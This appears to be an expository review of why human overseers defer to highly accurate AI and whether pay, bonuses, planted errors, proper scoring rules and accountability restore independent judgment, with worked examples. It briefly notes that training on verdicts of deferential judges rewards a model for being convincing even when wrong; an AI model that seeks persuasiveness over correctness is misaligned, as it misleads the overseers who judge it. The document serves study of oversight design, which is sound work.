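# Payment, scoring rules and accountability as remedies for human deference to capable AI

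## What deference to AI is and why oversight needs independent judgment

Deference to AI means adopting an AI system's answer in place of one's own judgment. It matters most among overseers, the people whose job is to judge whether an AI's output is right or acceptable, such as doctors who sign machine-written reports, programmers who approve machine-written code, and contractors whom AI developers pay to grade answers. Overseers tend to accept the AI's answers, and in experiments they accept most of the wrong ones too. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have tried to make people judge for themselves, chiefly through money, feedback and the duty to justify a decision to someone else.

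Suppose a company pays a reviewer to check 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, and the reviewer, working alone, picks the right one 70% of the time. If she approves everything, 950 of the final answers are right and she catches none of the 50 errors. If she overrules the AI whenever she disagrees with it, the final answers are all her own, and only 700 are right. Assume her mistakes are independent of the AI's. She then disagrees with it on 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of those. If she has only the two answers to go on, her best policy is to defer to the AI on every question.

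Now suppose she knows part of the field well. She is right on 98% of the 200 questions in that part and 63% of the other 800, which still averages 70%, while the AI is right on 95% of each set. On the familiar questions, she should trust her own judgment over the AI's. They will disagree on about 14 of them, she will be right on about 10 of those, and the final score will rise from 950 to 956. Approving the AI's answer in those 14 cases would be overreliance, which means deferring when one's own judgment, or a check worth making, would have done better. On the unfamiliar questions, she should keep deferring, although the AI will be wrong in about 25 of their disagreements.

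Researchers often use a simpler definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, counts every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance and every rejected right answer as under-reliance. By that count, the reviewer who approves everything over-relies 50 times, even in the version of the case where she had no better policy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this way of counting in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. The rational reviewer with the patch of expertise follows the AI in about 306 of 320 disagreements, or 96%. The reviewer who approves everything follows it in 100%, so she over-relies a little and gets six fewer answers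 right per thousand than the rational reviewer.

The most the reviewer can add to the AI's accuracy is also six in a thousand. Guo and colleagues use the better of the human alone and the AI alone as their baseline (here 95%), and the best score anyone could reach by combining the two as their benchmark (here 95.6%). When the AI is very good, the gap between baseline and benchmark can be tiny, and if only final accuracy mattered, the company might reasonably stop paying a reviewer.

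### What a check is for

The company also wants her reviews to warn it if the AI becomes less accurate. Someone had to establish the 95% figure by testing the AI against ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of both the AI and the overseer. Suppose that after an update, or on a new kind of question, the AI's accuracy drops to 60%. The log of a reviewer who approves everything would look the same as before, but a reviewer who writes down her own answer before looking at the AI's would now disagree with it on about 460 questions in a thousand, up from 320.

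Her disagreement is also useful in ordinary times. In the simple version of the case, the AI is wrong on 11% of the answers she disputes and 2% of those she agrees with, so a specialist with time to check only a few hundred cases should start with the disputed ones. Her view is an independent judgment, meaning that it gives information about the truth beyond what the AI's answer already gives. A judgment that just repeats the AI's adds no such information, however often it is correct. Her judgment can be independent even if it is less accurate than the AI's, and even if she records a doubt and then approves the answer anyway.

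In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. An overseer who approves everything achieves none of these. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges organisations to have people oversee high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed arrangements can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

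Much overreliance starts from automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it, as when a code-review tool lists no security hole and the programmer does not look for one. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence, as when a radiologist signs a machine's report of a normal scan although a fracture is visible on the screen. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the same habit in people who evaluate AI for a living. They may assume the model is highly competent because they think nobody would pay them to evaluate it otherwise.

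Automation bias concerns how a person reaches a decision, and overreliance concerns whether deferring was the worse choice. One can occur without the other. The reviewer could skip the evidence on all 800 unfamiliar questions and lose no accuracy. Trust is distinct from both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something people do, whatever they feel about the machine. A reviewer may thoroughly distrust an AI and still approve its answers to save time.

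### How to measure reliance

The override rate is the share of cases in which the person rejects the AI's answer. It means little unless we split it into the rate on right answers and the rate on wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer checks an AI's answers to 1,000 questions and overrides 2% of them more or less at random. The company then introduces a bonus, and with the same AI and the same questions, her override rate rises to 6%. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

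| Reviewer | AI answers accepted | Override rate, right answers | Override rate, wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 98% | 2% | 2% | 93.2% |
| After: more suspicious of everything | 94% | 6% | 6% | 89.6% |
| After: somewhat better at spotting errors | 94% | 5% | 20% | 91.0% |
| After: much better at spotting errors | 94% | 2% | 82% | 97.2% |

Reporting only the drop in acceptance would not distinguish these three outcomes, and in two of them the bonus reduced accuracy. In the row with 20%, the reviewer catches ten errors where she used to catch one, but the final answers are less accurate. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small rise in the rate of false alarms outweighs the gain. Whether this result is good for the company depends on whether it wanted accurate decisions or a reviewer who catches the AI's errors. Guo and colleagues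 formalize a related distinction by splitting a person's shortfall from the best attainable score into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and a loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Another measure is people's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. This equals the override rate on wrong answers when there are two possible answers, but it can be lower when there are more, because a person may replace one wrong answer with another.

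Some studies record the person's own answer before the AI's appears, which lets them separate people who switched to the AI's answer from those who had already reached it unaided. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore distinguishes the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's, from the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two ratios for the same purpose. Relative AI-reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on AI-reliance and 0% on self-reliance, even though approving everything is the best policy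 available to her in the simple version of the case.

Comparing people who use an AI with an unaided group doing the same task shows what the aid changed. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a 94% reliable monitoring aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The aided students still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.67 against 83.68). Without the unaided group, nobody could have told whether the six events were just hard to see.

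All these measures assume that an answer is clearly right or wrong and that the person accepts or rejects it in full. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a large language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. Most of the experimental evidence comes from tasks with clearly right or wrong answers.

### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let judges supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers often use the judges' verdicts to train the model. Deference is especially harmful in that case, because training on the verdicts of a judge who accepts any convincing answer rewards the model for being convincing, even when it is wrong.

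In debate, two experts or two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge, acting as the overseer, decides which is correct. The hope is that an opponent will expose a falsehood the judge would have missed. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge may question a single expert who argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is right only half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both with human judges on scientific and technical topics that few laypeople know. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it.

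In ordinary consultancy, where the AI may have to argue for a wrong answer, a judge who always defers scores 50%, so the design guarantees that deference does badly. Real overseers face an AI that is usually right. In open consultancy the AI argues for the answer it would give, and a judge who always defers scores whatever the AI scores, which is 95% in the reviewer's case. Recchia and colleagues therefore ask whether an oversight method does better than always deferring to the model, a much harder test than beating ordinary consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also avoids a comparison in which the consultant has to argue for falsehoods.

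Formal work on debate reduces the need for human judgment but doesn't remove it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in these protocols an efficient algorithm does most of the verifying, and only a few human judgments are needed to catch a wrong claim. If the person making those judgments has deferred to the AI, the protocol no longer guarantees that a wrong claim will be caught.

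### Why the question presses now

AI can now be right about 95% of the time, at least on examinations. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

In medicine, AI models have been compared directly with the people who would check their work. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, graded against criteria that doctors wrote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could still improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, newer models outscored physicians with no editing. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, covers clinical work, and about a third of its examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. On that test, GPT-5.4 scored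 59.0 and doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 60.5.

The 43.7 is a score for writing answers, and judging someone else's answer may be easier. But a score near 60 means the model's answers still have many faults to find, and the doctors who would check them write worse answers than the model does.

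### The remedies under test

The simplest remedy is to raise the stakes, meaning the difference in the overseer's reward between a correct and an incorrect final decision. The hope is that more money will outweigh the effort, in time and attention, of working out a case or checking it. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays people for stated probabilities and maximises their expected pay when they report what they truly believe, so a reviewer who is 80% sure does best to say 80%. Feedback tells overseers afterwards whether their decisions were right. This requires ground truth, and one way to get it is to plant errors among the AI's answers. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions. It can cover how the overseer reached a decision (process accountability) or only the result (outcome accountability).

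## When a rational, paid overseer accepts the AI's answer

It helps to know how an ideal overseer would respond to higher stakes before asking how real people do. This overseer knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are, and weighs only her pay against her effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built a simple model of her choice to accept the AI's answer or not, which they used to train AI systems that work better with people. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, used the model to argue that badly designed pay can cause overreliance even in someone who reasons without mistakes.

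### Accepting or solving

The overseer sees the AI's answer and the probability that it is right, P_AI. She can accept the answer at no cost. Or she can set it aside and solve the question herself, which costs her effort worth k and gives her a probability P_H of being right. A right final answer earns her a reward g, and a wrong one costs her a penalty b. Her expected payoffs are:

Accept: P_AI × g − (1 − P_AI) × b

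Solve: P_H × g − (1 − P_H) × b − k

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − k/(g + b)

The stakes are g + b, and k/(g + b) is how much accuracy the overseer will give up to save herself the work.

On the part of the field she knows well, the reviewer from the previous section is right 98% of the time and the AI 95%. If solving a question takes 50 cents' worth of her time and the stakes are $5, the effort term is 0.50/5, or 10 percentage points, so she accepts any answer that is at least 88% likely to be right. She would be more accurate alone, but the three extra points are worth only 15 cents to her. She starts solving questions herself once the stakes exceed $16.67. At $20, for example, the effort term is 2.5 points and her threshold is 95.5%, just above the AI's accuracy.

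On the unfamiliar questions, where she is right 63% of the time and the AI 95%, no stakes will make her switch to her own answers. Raising the stakes pushes the effort term towards zero and her threshold towards 63%, which is still well below the AI's accuracy. If she replaced its answers with her own anyway, higher stakes would only increase her losses: at $20 a question, she would lose an average of $6.40 on each, plus her effort. Money can induce a rational overseer to substitute her own answer only where she is more accurate than the AI, and there are fewer such questions each time the AI improves.

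The effort of solving a problem can lead even an expert to accept the AI's answer instead. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and solving the problem costs half the reward. A person who never makes a mistake still accepts every answer that the AI is at least 75% sure of. If the penalty is five times the reward, the cut-off rises to about 92%.

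Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance when someone accepts an answer from an AI that is less accurate than she is. Whether the label is fair depends on whose costs count. On the familiar questions, each time the reviewer saves herself 50 cents of work by accepting the AI's answer, an employer who values a right answer at $100 loses $3. An employer who values it at $10 loses 30 cents, which is less than the work saved, and should prefer that she accept.

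### A bonus for independent answers

Holstein and colleagues propose to cancel the effort term with a bonus, θ, which the overseer receives only if she solves the question herself and gets it right. This adds P_H × θ to the expected payoff from solving, so she now accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (P_H × θ − k)/(g + b)

The last term vanishes if the bonus θ equals k/P_H. She collects the bonus with probability P_H, so its expected value is k, which reimburses her for her effort. For the reviewer, the bonus is 51 cents on a familiar question and 79 cents on an unfamiliar one. She then solves the question herself when she is more accurate than the AI and accepts its answer when she isn't.

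The designer of the bonus would have to know how much effort each kind of question takes each overseer, and how accurately she would answer it. Holstein and colleagues concede that both are hard to observe. Setting the bonus too high can lower accuracy. At stakes of $1, any bonus above about $1.30 would lead the reviewer to solve the unfamiliar questions too, and accuracy on them would drop from 95% to 63%. Holstein and colleagues used averages to set the fixed bonus in their own experiment. They assumed that solving one image takes 20 seconds, and chose a bonus that would give the same expected pay to someone who always solved and someone who always accepted.

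The designer would also have to know that the overseer worked out the answer herself. An overseer who has seen the AI's answer can choose to "solve" and then type that answer in, as some of Holstein and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Copying takes almost no effort and earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. She now copies when P_AI is at least P_H − k/(g + b + θ), so the bonus only raises the stakes by θ. With stakes of $5 and a bonus of 51 cents, the reviewer's threshold on familiar questions rises only from 88% to 88.9%, and she keeps submitting the AI's answers.

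### Checking instead of solving

Most overseers check the AI's work without redoing the whole task. A programmer reading machine-written code, for example, may find a fault in a program she could not have written. The accept-or-solve model leaves out this kind of checking. The calculation below is an original extension of the model that includes it, uses invented figures, and does not come from either paper.

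Let q be the AI's accuracy (P_AI above) and S the stakes. A check costs c. It catches a wrong answer with probability d, and it wrongly overturns a right answer with probability f. Suppose that catching an error is enough to put it right, as it is when there are only two possible answers. A check then turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability (1 − q)d and a right one into a wrong one with probability qf. It pays when

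S × [(1 − q)d − qf] > c

Let the check cost 50 cents, catch half of the errors (d = 0.5) and overturn 2% of right answers (f = 0.02).

| AI accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Right answers overturned per 1,000 | Net change in right answers | Stakes at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | +32 | about $16 |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | +6 | about $83 |
| 96% | 20 | 19.2 | +0.8 | $625 |
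| 99% | 5 | 19.8 | −14.8 | none |

When an AI is 99% accurate, the reviewer's check does more harm than good. She flags about 25 of every thousand answers as errors, and 20 of those flags are false, so even when she finds what looks like an error, she should accept the AI's answer. Raising the stakes can't help, because it multiplies the expected loss from overriding the AI.

The break-even point comes when the AI's error rate equals f/(f + d), here 3.8%. Doctors have long used a similar formula to decide when a diagnostic test is worth doing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's "test threshold", the probability of disease below which a doctor should rule the disease out without testing. If missing a case and treating a healthy patient are equally bad, this threshold reduces to f/(f + d), where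 the disease corresponds to the AI's error and the test to the overseer's check.

As the AI improves, it matters more that reviewers leave right answers alone. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who caught every error but overturned 2% of right answers would lower the final score. One who caught half of the errors and overturned 0.2% of right answers would raise it, and checking would pay her at stakes of about $166. A reviewer who catches half of the errors (d = 0.5) can overturn at most one right answer in 18 without lowering the score when the AI is 90% accurate, one in about 200 at 99%, and one in about 2,000 at 99.9%. Training that teaches overseers only to be suspicious would make them worse at leaving right answers alone.

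Missed errors and false alarms often do different amounts of harm, but the analysis so far weights them equally. A security hole that reaches customers is far worse than an hour spent rewriting sound code. In the 99% case, if a missed error is more than about four times as bad as a wrongly overturned answer, checking is worthwhile when the stakes are high enough. Medicine has far larger differences. For hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report a test threshold of 8.2% if the patient is stable and 0.08% if not.

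An organisation can also make false alarms cheaper. Suppose the reviewer only flags doubtful answers, and a specialist who is always right settles each one for $5. A false alarm then wastes $5, but the final answer is still correct. Even with the original reviewer and an AI that is 99% accurate, this arrangement pays for itself at stakes of about $125.

### The price of vigilance when errors are rare

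Even an overseer who never spoils a right answer becomes expensive to motivate as the AI gets more accurate. With f = 0, the stakes needed for a 50-cent check that catches half of the errors are $10 at 90% accuracy, $100 at 99% and $1,000 at 99.9%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this for workers who choose how hard to look for AI errors and never overturn a right answer. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, keeping effort above any fixed level requires expected pay that grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The theorem also covers more elaborate rules that depend only on accuracy, including non-linear bonuses, spot checks against known answers and comparisons with other workers. It allows for workers who dislike risk too, although in this general case the proven minimum pay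 grows more slowly.

Rewards are expensive because the employer has to pay for every right answer, including those that needed no checking. If it offered $100 per right answer to get a reviewer to do a 50-cent check of a 99% accurate AI, it would pay out on nearly every question, and the reviewer could earn the reward 99% of the time without looking. A $100 fine for each wrong answer would create the same incentive for far less money, but Yin and colleagues rule out negative pay, and few employees could afford such fines or would agree to them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who identified the problem, conclude that a company might rationally hold back a good AI, let it run unsupervised, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps its staff attentive.

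Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct it. A worker's incentive to make an effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors and the size of the bonus, rather than on how often the AI fails by itself.

In the checking condition, planting errors lowers the accuracy that the overseer faces. When the AI is 99% accurate, no stakes are high enough to make the original reviewer's check worthwhile for her. If the employer plants errors in 10% of the answers, stakes of about $14 are enough. But her check is no better than before. For every thousand genuine answers, she still catches five errors and spoils 20 right answers, and the employer now pays her to do it. This harm doesn't appear in Yin and colleagues' model, which contains no false alarms. Planted errors can motivate an overseer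 to check, but the extra checking is useful only if her false-alarm rate is low or what she flags gets a second look.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the effort of fixing errors. Their worker does the task by hand, hands it to the AI unchecked, or hands it over and verifies the result. If she finds an error, she must redo the task with full effort and may still fail, which makes checking less attractive. They also show that small differences between workers can make them behave very differently. Of two workers who are equally poor at verifying, one may do everything by hand while the other, who is slightly slower, delegates everything unchecked. If the AI improves, the first worker may also start delegating everything unchecked, and the quality of her work can then fall.

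### How well the assumptions hold

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI that gave a probability for each one. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements the AI rated 90% likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct verdict and a chance at $20 that depended on the accuracy of their stated probabilities, and they saw the right answer after each statement. An ideal overseer, who is rational and knows how accurate she is, would do at least as well as the AI alone. The participants did worse than the AI alone when it was confident. They gave its assessments roughly the right weight but overrated their own information.

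A reviewer who overestimates her own accuracy may rely on the AI too little, and higher stakes can make this worse. Suppose she believes she is right on 97% of the unfamiliar questions but is actually right on 63%. At stakes of $5 her mistake is harmless, because solving the questions herself takes enough effort that she still accepts the AI's answers. At $50 her threshold for accepting them rises to 96%, so she starts solving the questions and accuracy drops by 32 points. Misjudging the AI also causes problems in Huang and colleagues' model, where workers who overestimate it delegate too much, and those who underestimate it do more by hand and miss some of its benefits.

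Risk neutrality matters less. Solving the problem and accepting the AI's answer lead to the same two payments, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, and differ only in how likely each is. Effort aside, an overseer who dislikes risk still prefers whichever option is more likely to be right. Her attitude to risk affects how large a given bonus or fine feels, and so how much effort she will put in, but it gives her no reason to check when checking would make the final answer less accurate.

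The assumption that effort yields a fixed amount of accuracy is more doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues' participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the information they gathered was only slightly less precise, which suggests that much of the extra effort they made when it was less confident achieved little. The detection rate may also fall as errors become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If overseers of AI behave in the same way, the table above overstates the share of errors they would catch at 99%. It may also overstate false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, study the effect as a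 shift in criterion, and people who demand more evidence before reporting a target should raise fewer false alarms.

Planted targets may restore some of the lost vigilance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a search task and told people afterwards how they had done. People missed fewer of the rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the rare ones. Eye tracking showed that people had become better at looking for the features of the planted targets, rather than inspecting more items. So an overseer who trains on planted arithmetic slips may get no better at noticing an invented citation.

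The assumption that most often fails is that the overseer's stakes match the harm from a missed error. Suppose a missed error costs the company $1,000 and the reviewer $5. With the 90% accurate AI, a check is worth $32 to the company but only 16 cents to the reviewer, and it costs her 50 cents, so she rationally skips it. Huang and colleagues model this gap by giving the institution its own payoffs, and find that delegation can benefit the worker while harming the institution. They illustrate the model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% when using an AI, which itself matched them in 36.8%. The clinician also took about a third less time with the AI. These results are consistent with rationally giving up some accuracy to save time, but with so few cases they could equally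 reflect chance or misplaced trust.

Companies' stakes can also differ from society's. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that pay for both AI capacity and verification. If their AI systems pose no common risk and capacity is fixed, firms may even verify more than is best for society. When there is a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely for everyone else. Moving a little spending from capacity to verification then raises welfare, even where extra verification at unchanged capacity would not.

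The checking condition also assumes that q is known, but the AI's accuracy can decline unnoticed. Bansal and colleagues warn that this is why their policy of trusting a confident AI "can be dangerous" in real settings. A reviewer who notices the decline protects her own pay, but the company would gain far more from her warning than she would, because it may have hundreds of reviewers accepting answers from the same AI.

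## What proper scoring rules reward when an AI's answer is in view

An overseer who can only accept or reject an AI's answer cannot report a doubt too small to change her verdict. She accepts the answer whether she thinks it is 79% or 99% likely to be right. A scoring rule pays her for stating the probability itself, so the company can see the difference. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a proper rule strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief earns less.

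### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let q be the probability that the reviewer states for "yes" on a yes/no question. The quadratic rule, often called the Brier score, gives her:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is yes

1 − q² if the answer is no

The logarithmic rule gives her ln q if the answer is yes and ln(1 − q) if it is no. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) states both rules more generally, letting the company add a fixed sum to the score and multiply it by any positive number. Neither change affects which report is best. We call the multiplier the scale, so at a scale of $10 a perfect quadratic score earns $10.

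Suppose the reviewer believes that "yes" has probability p. Her expected quadratic score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she states. It is zero when q equals p and lowers her score otherwise, so she does best to state what she believes. If her report differs from her belief by x, her score falls by x² on average. If she believes 80% and states 70%, she loses 0.01 on average, or 10 cents at a scale of $10. If she is off by one percentage point, she loses a tenth of a cent on average.

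Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is (p − q)/[q(1 − q)], which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the score again peaks when she reports her true belief. Small misreports also lower her expected score only slightly, but they lower it more as her belief approaches certainty. If she states 0% for something that turns out to be true, her loss is unlimited.

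Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the company paid q if the answer was yes and 1 − q if it was no. A reviewer who is 60% sure of yes would earn 0.52 on average by reporting 60% and 0.60 by claiming to be certain.

### Why copying a calibrated AI pays

An honest reviewer's expected quadratic score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when she has no idea and 0.91 when she is 90% sure. The source of her confidence doesn't affect her score. If the AI's stated probabilities are calibrated and she knows nothing beyond what its answer tells her, her best available belief is the AI's, so she does best by copying it. A proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting her belief honestly, even if she has formed no judgment of her own.

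She might still be willing to gather evidence in the hope of a better score. The following example, an original calculation with invented figures, shows how much the AI's answer reduces the expected gain from doing so. Suppose her own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. Without the AI, she starts with 50% confidence in each of the two answers, and the evidence raises her confidence in one of them to 70%. Her expected score rises from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of 0.04.

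Now put her beside an AI that is right 90% of the time. In a thousand questions, her evidence agrees with the AI on 660, and the AI is right on 630 of those, or 95%. Her evidence contradicts the AI on 340, and the AI is right on 270 of those, or 79%. The gain in her expected score equals the average squared change in her belief:

0.66 × (0.955 − 0.90)² + 0.34 × (0.794 − 0.90)² ≈ 0.0058

That is about a seventh of what the same evidence was worth without the AI. The last column of the table gives the scale at which the evidence becomes worth 50 cents of effort.

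| AI accuracy | Expected score from copying | Gain from her own evidence | Correct belief in the AI's answer when her evidence contradicts it | Scale at which the evidence pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | 0.04 | n/a | $12.50 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.0058 | 79% | about $87 |
| 95% | 0.9525 | 0.0017 | 89% | about $300 |
| 99% | 0.9901 | 0.00007 | 98% | about $6,700 |

In every row with an AI, the reviewer should still think the AI's answer is probably right when her evidence contradicts it. If the company asks only for a yes/no vote, she votes with the AI on all 1,000 questions, as she would have done without looking. The company then can't tell which 340 answers have a 21% chance of being wrong and which 660 have a 5% chance, which her stated probabilities would have shown.

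A reviewer gains more from her own evidence on questions she knows more about. The reviewer with expertise in some areas, working beside the 95% accurate AI, gains 0.033 on a familiar question and 0.0006 on an unfamiliar one. At a scale of $20, those gains are worth 66 cents and about one cent, so she works on the familiar questions and copies the AI on the rest. The company doesn't have to know which questions are familiar to her, though it would need to know this to set the bonus that Holstein and colleagues proposed.

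The figures in the table assume independent errors, but people and AI systems often get the same questions wrong. If the reviewer still averages 70% but is right only half the time on the questions the AI gets wrong, the gain from her evidence alongside the 90% accurate AI falls from 0.0058 to 0.0019.

The company could avoid the problem by asking for her probability before it shows her the AI's answer. The evidence would then be worth the full 0.04 to her, and the company could combine her report with the AI's answer to get the same 79% or 95%. This works only if she can't consult the AI, or another one like it, on her own.

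### Paying only for improvement on the AI

If reviewers must see the AI's answer, the company can at least avoid paying them for copying it by subtracting the AI's score from theirs. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes market scoring rules, which apply the same subtraction to a chain of forecasters. Each forecaster may change the current probability and earns the score of the new figure minus the score of the old one. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) points out that paying a group therefore costs no more than paying an individual.

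Let the AI make the first forecast, a, that its own answer is right. The reviewer replaces it with q and earns

scale × [(o − a)² − (o − q)²]

where o is 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If she copies the AI, she earns nothing. But the AI's score is the same whatever she does, so subtracting it takes an equal amount away from every option she has. At a scale of $10, copying the 90% accurate AI used to earn her $9.10 on average and now earns her nothing, while gathering evidence adds just under 6 cents to her expected pay in both cases. She still won't do 50 cents' worth of work for it.

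The subtraction helps only if the company uses the savings to raise the payment scale. At a scale of $87, the evidence is worth the effort. That scale costs the company 50 cents a question under the improvement rule but would cost about $79 under the plain quadratic rule.

However, the reviewer can now lose money. If her evidence supports the AI, she raises its 90% to 95%, and she owes nearly $9 if the answer is wrong. With the 99% accurate AI and the scale it requires, she would owe about $76. The company could cover such losses by adding a fixed fee to each question, but it would then again be paying reviewers who just copy the AI's answer.

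It is also unclear whether the scale should go up. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats the scale of a market scoring rule as the price the sponsor pays for information, and suggests lowering it once key information is public. An accurate AI's answer is that kind of information. A company that cares only about the final answer to each question has little reason to pay $87 prices for a reviewer's weak evidence. It has more reason if it also wants her doubts as a warning that the AI is getting worse.

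### Rules designed to induce effort

Proper rules differ in how strongly they reward gathering evidence. When a reviewer works beside an AI that is 99% accurate instead of without one, the value of her evidence falls by a factor of 540 under the quadratic rule and about 25 under the logarithmic rule. If her evidence contradicts the AI, her estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong more than doubles, from 1% to 2.3%. The quadratic rule gives almost no reward for this because it squares the change of 1.3 percentage points, whereas the logarithmic rule rewards the relative change.

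Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper scoring rule that maximises how much more an agent can expect to score by reporting what she believes after making an effort than by reporting what she believed before. Before making any effort, the reviewer believes the AI's answer is correct with a probability equal to the AI's accuracy.

In her case, if pay can't fall below zero or rise above a fixed maximum, the best rule is a bet at the AI's own odds. (This result and the figures below are again original calculations.) The reviewer says only whether the AI's answer is more or less than 90% likely to be right. If she says "less" and the answer is wrong, she receives $12.50. If she says "more" and it is right, she receives $1.39. Otherwise she gets nothing. Without evidence, she earns an average of $1.25 whichever she says. With evidence, she earns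 an average of $1.75, and the extra 50 cents just covers her effort.

With the 99% accurate AI, the prizes become $125 and $1.26, and the average pay needed is still $1.75. Yin and colleagues proved that pay has to grow as errors become rare, but their theorem covers only rules that depend on accuracy alone. The bet also depends on whether she backed the AI, and it pays 99 times as much for a caught error as for a confirmed right answer.

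The bet works only if the company knows how accurate the AI is. Suppose the company sets the prizes assuming 99% accuracy, but the reviewer realises that the AI is only 98% accurate. She can earn $2.50 a question by betting against every answer unread, and gathering evidence would add only 12 cents. Her sudden run of bets against the AI would at least alert the company. If the AI is actually 99.5% accurate, she can bet on every answer unread, and gathering evidence would add only 6 cents. The company also needs to know whether the AI was right on every question it pays on. If it can establish this for only one question in twenty, it has to multiply the prizes by twenty, which raises the reward for a caught error to $2,500.

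A company that knows less needs a rule that works tolerably well in many situations. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers a principal who doesn't know what information the agent can obtain, such as a teacher who wants students of varying ability to grade assignments carefully. The principal chooses the rule that gives the strongest incentive in the worst case, subject to a limit on payments. The familiar quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal in different settings.

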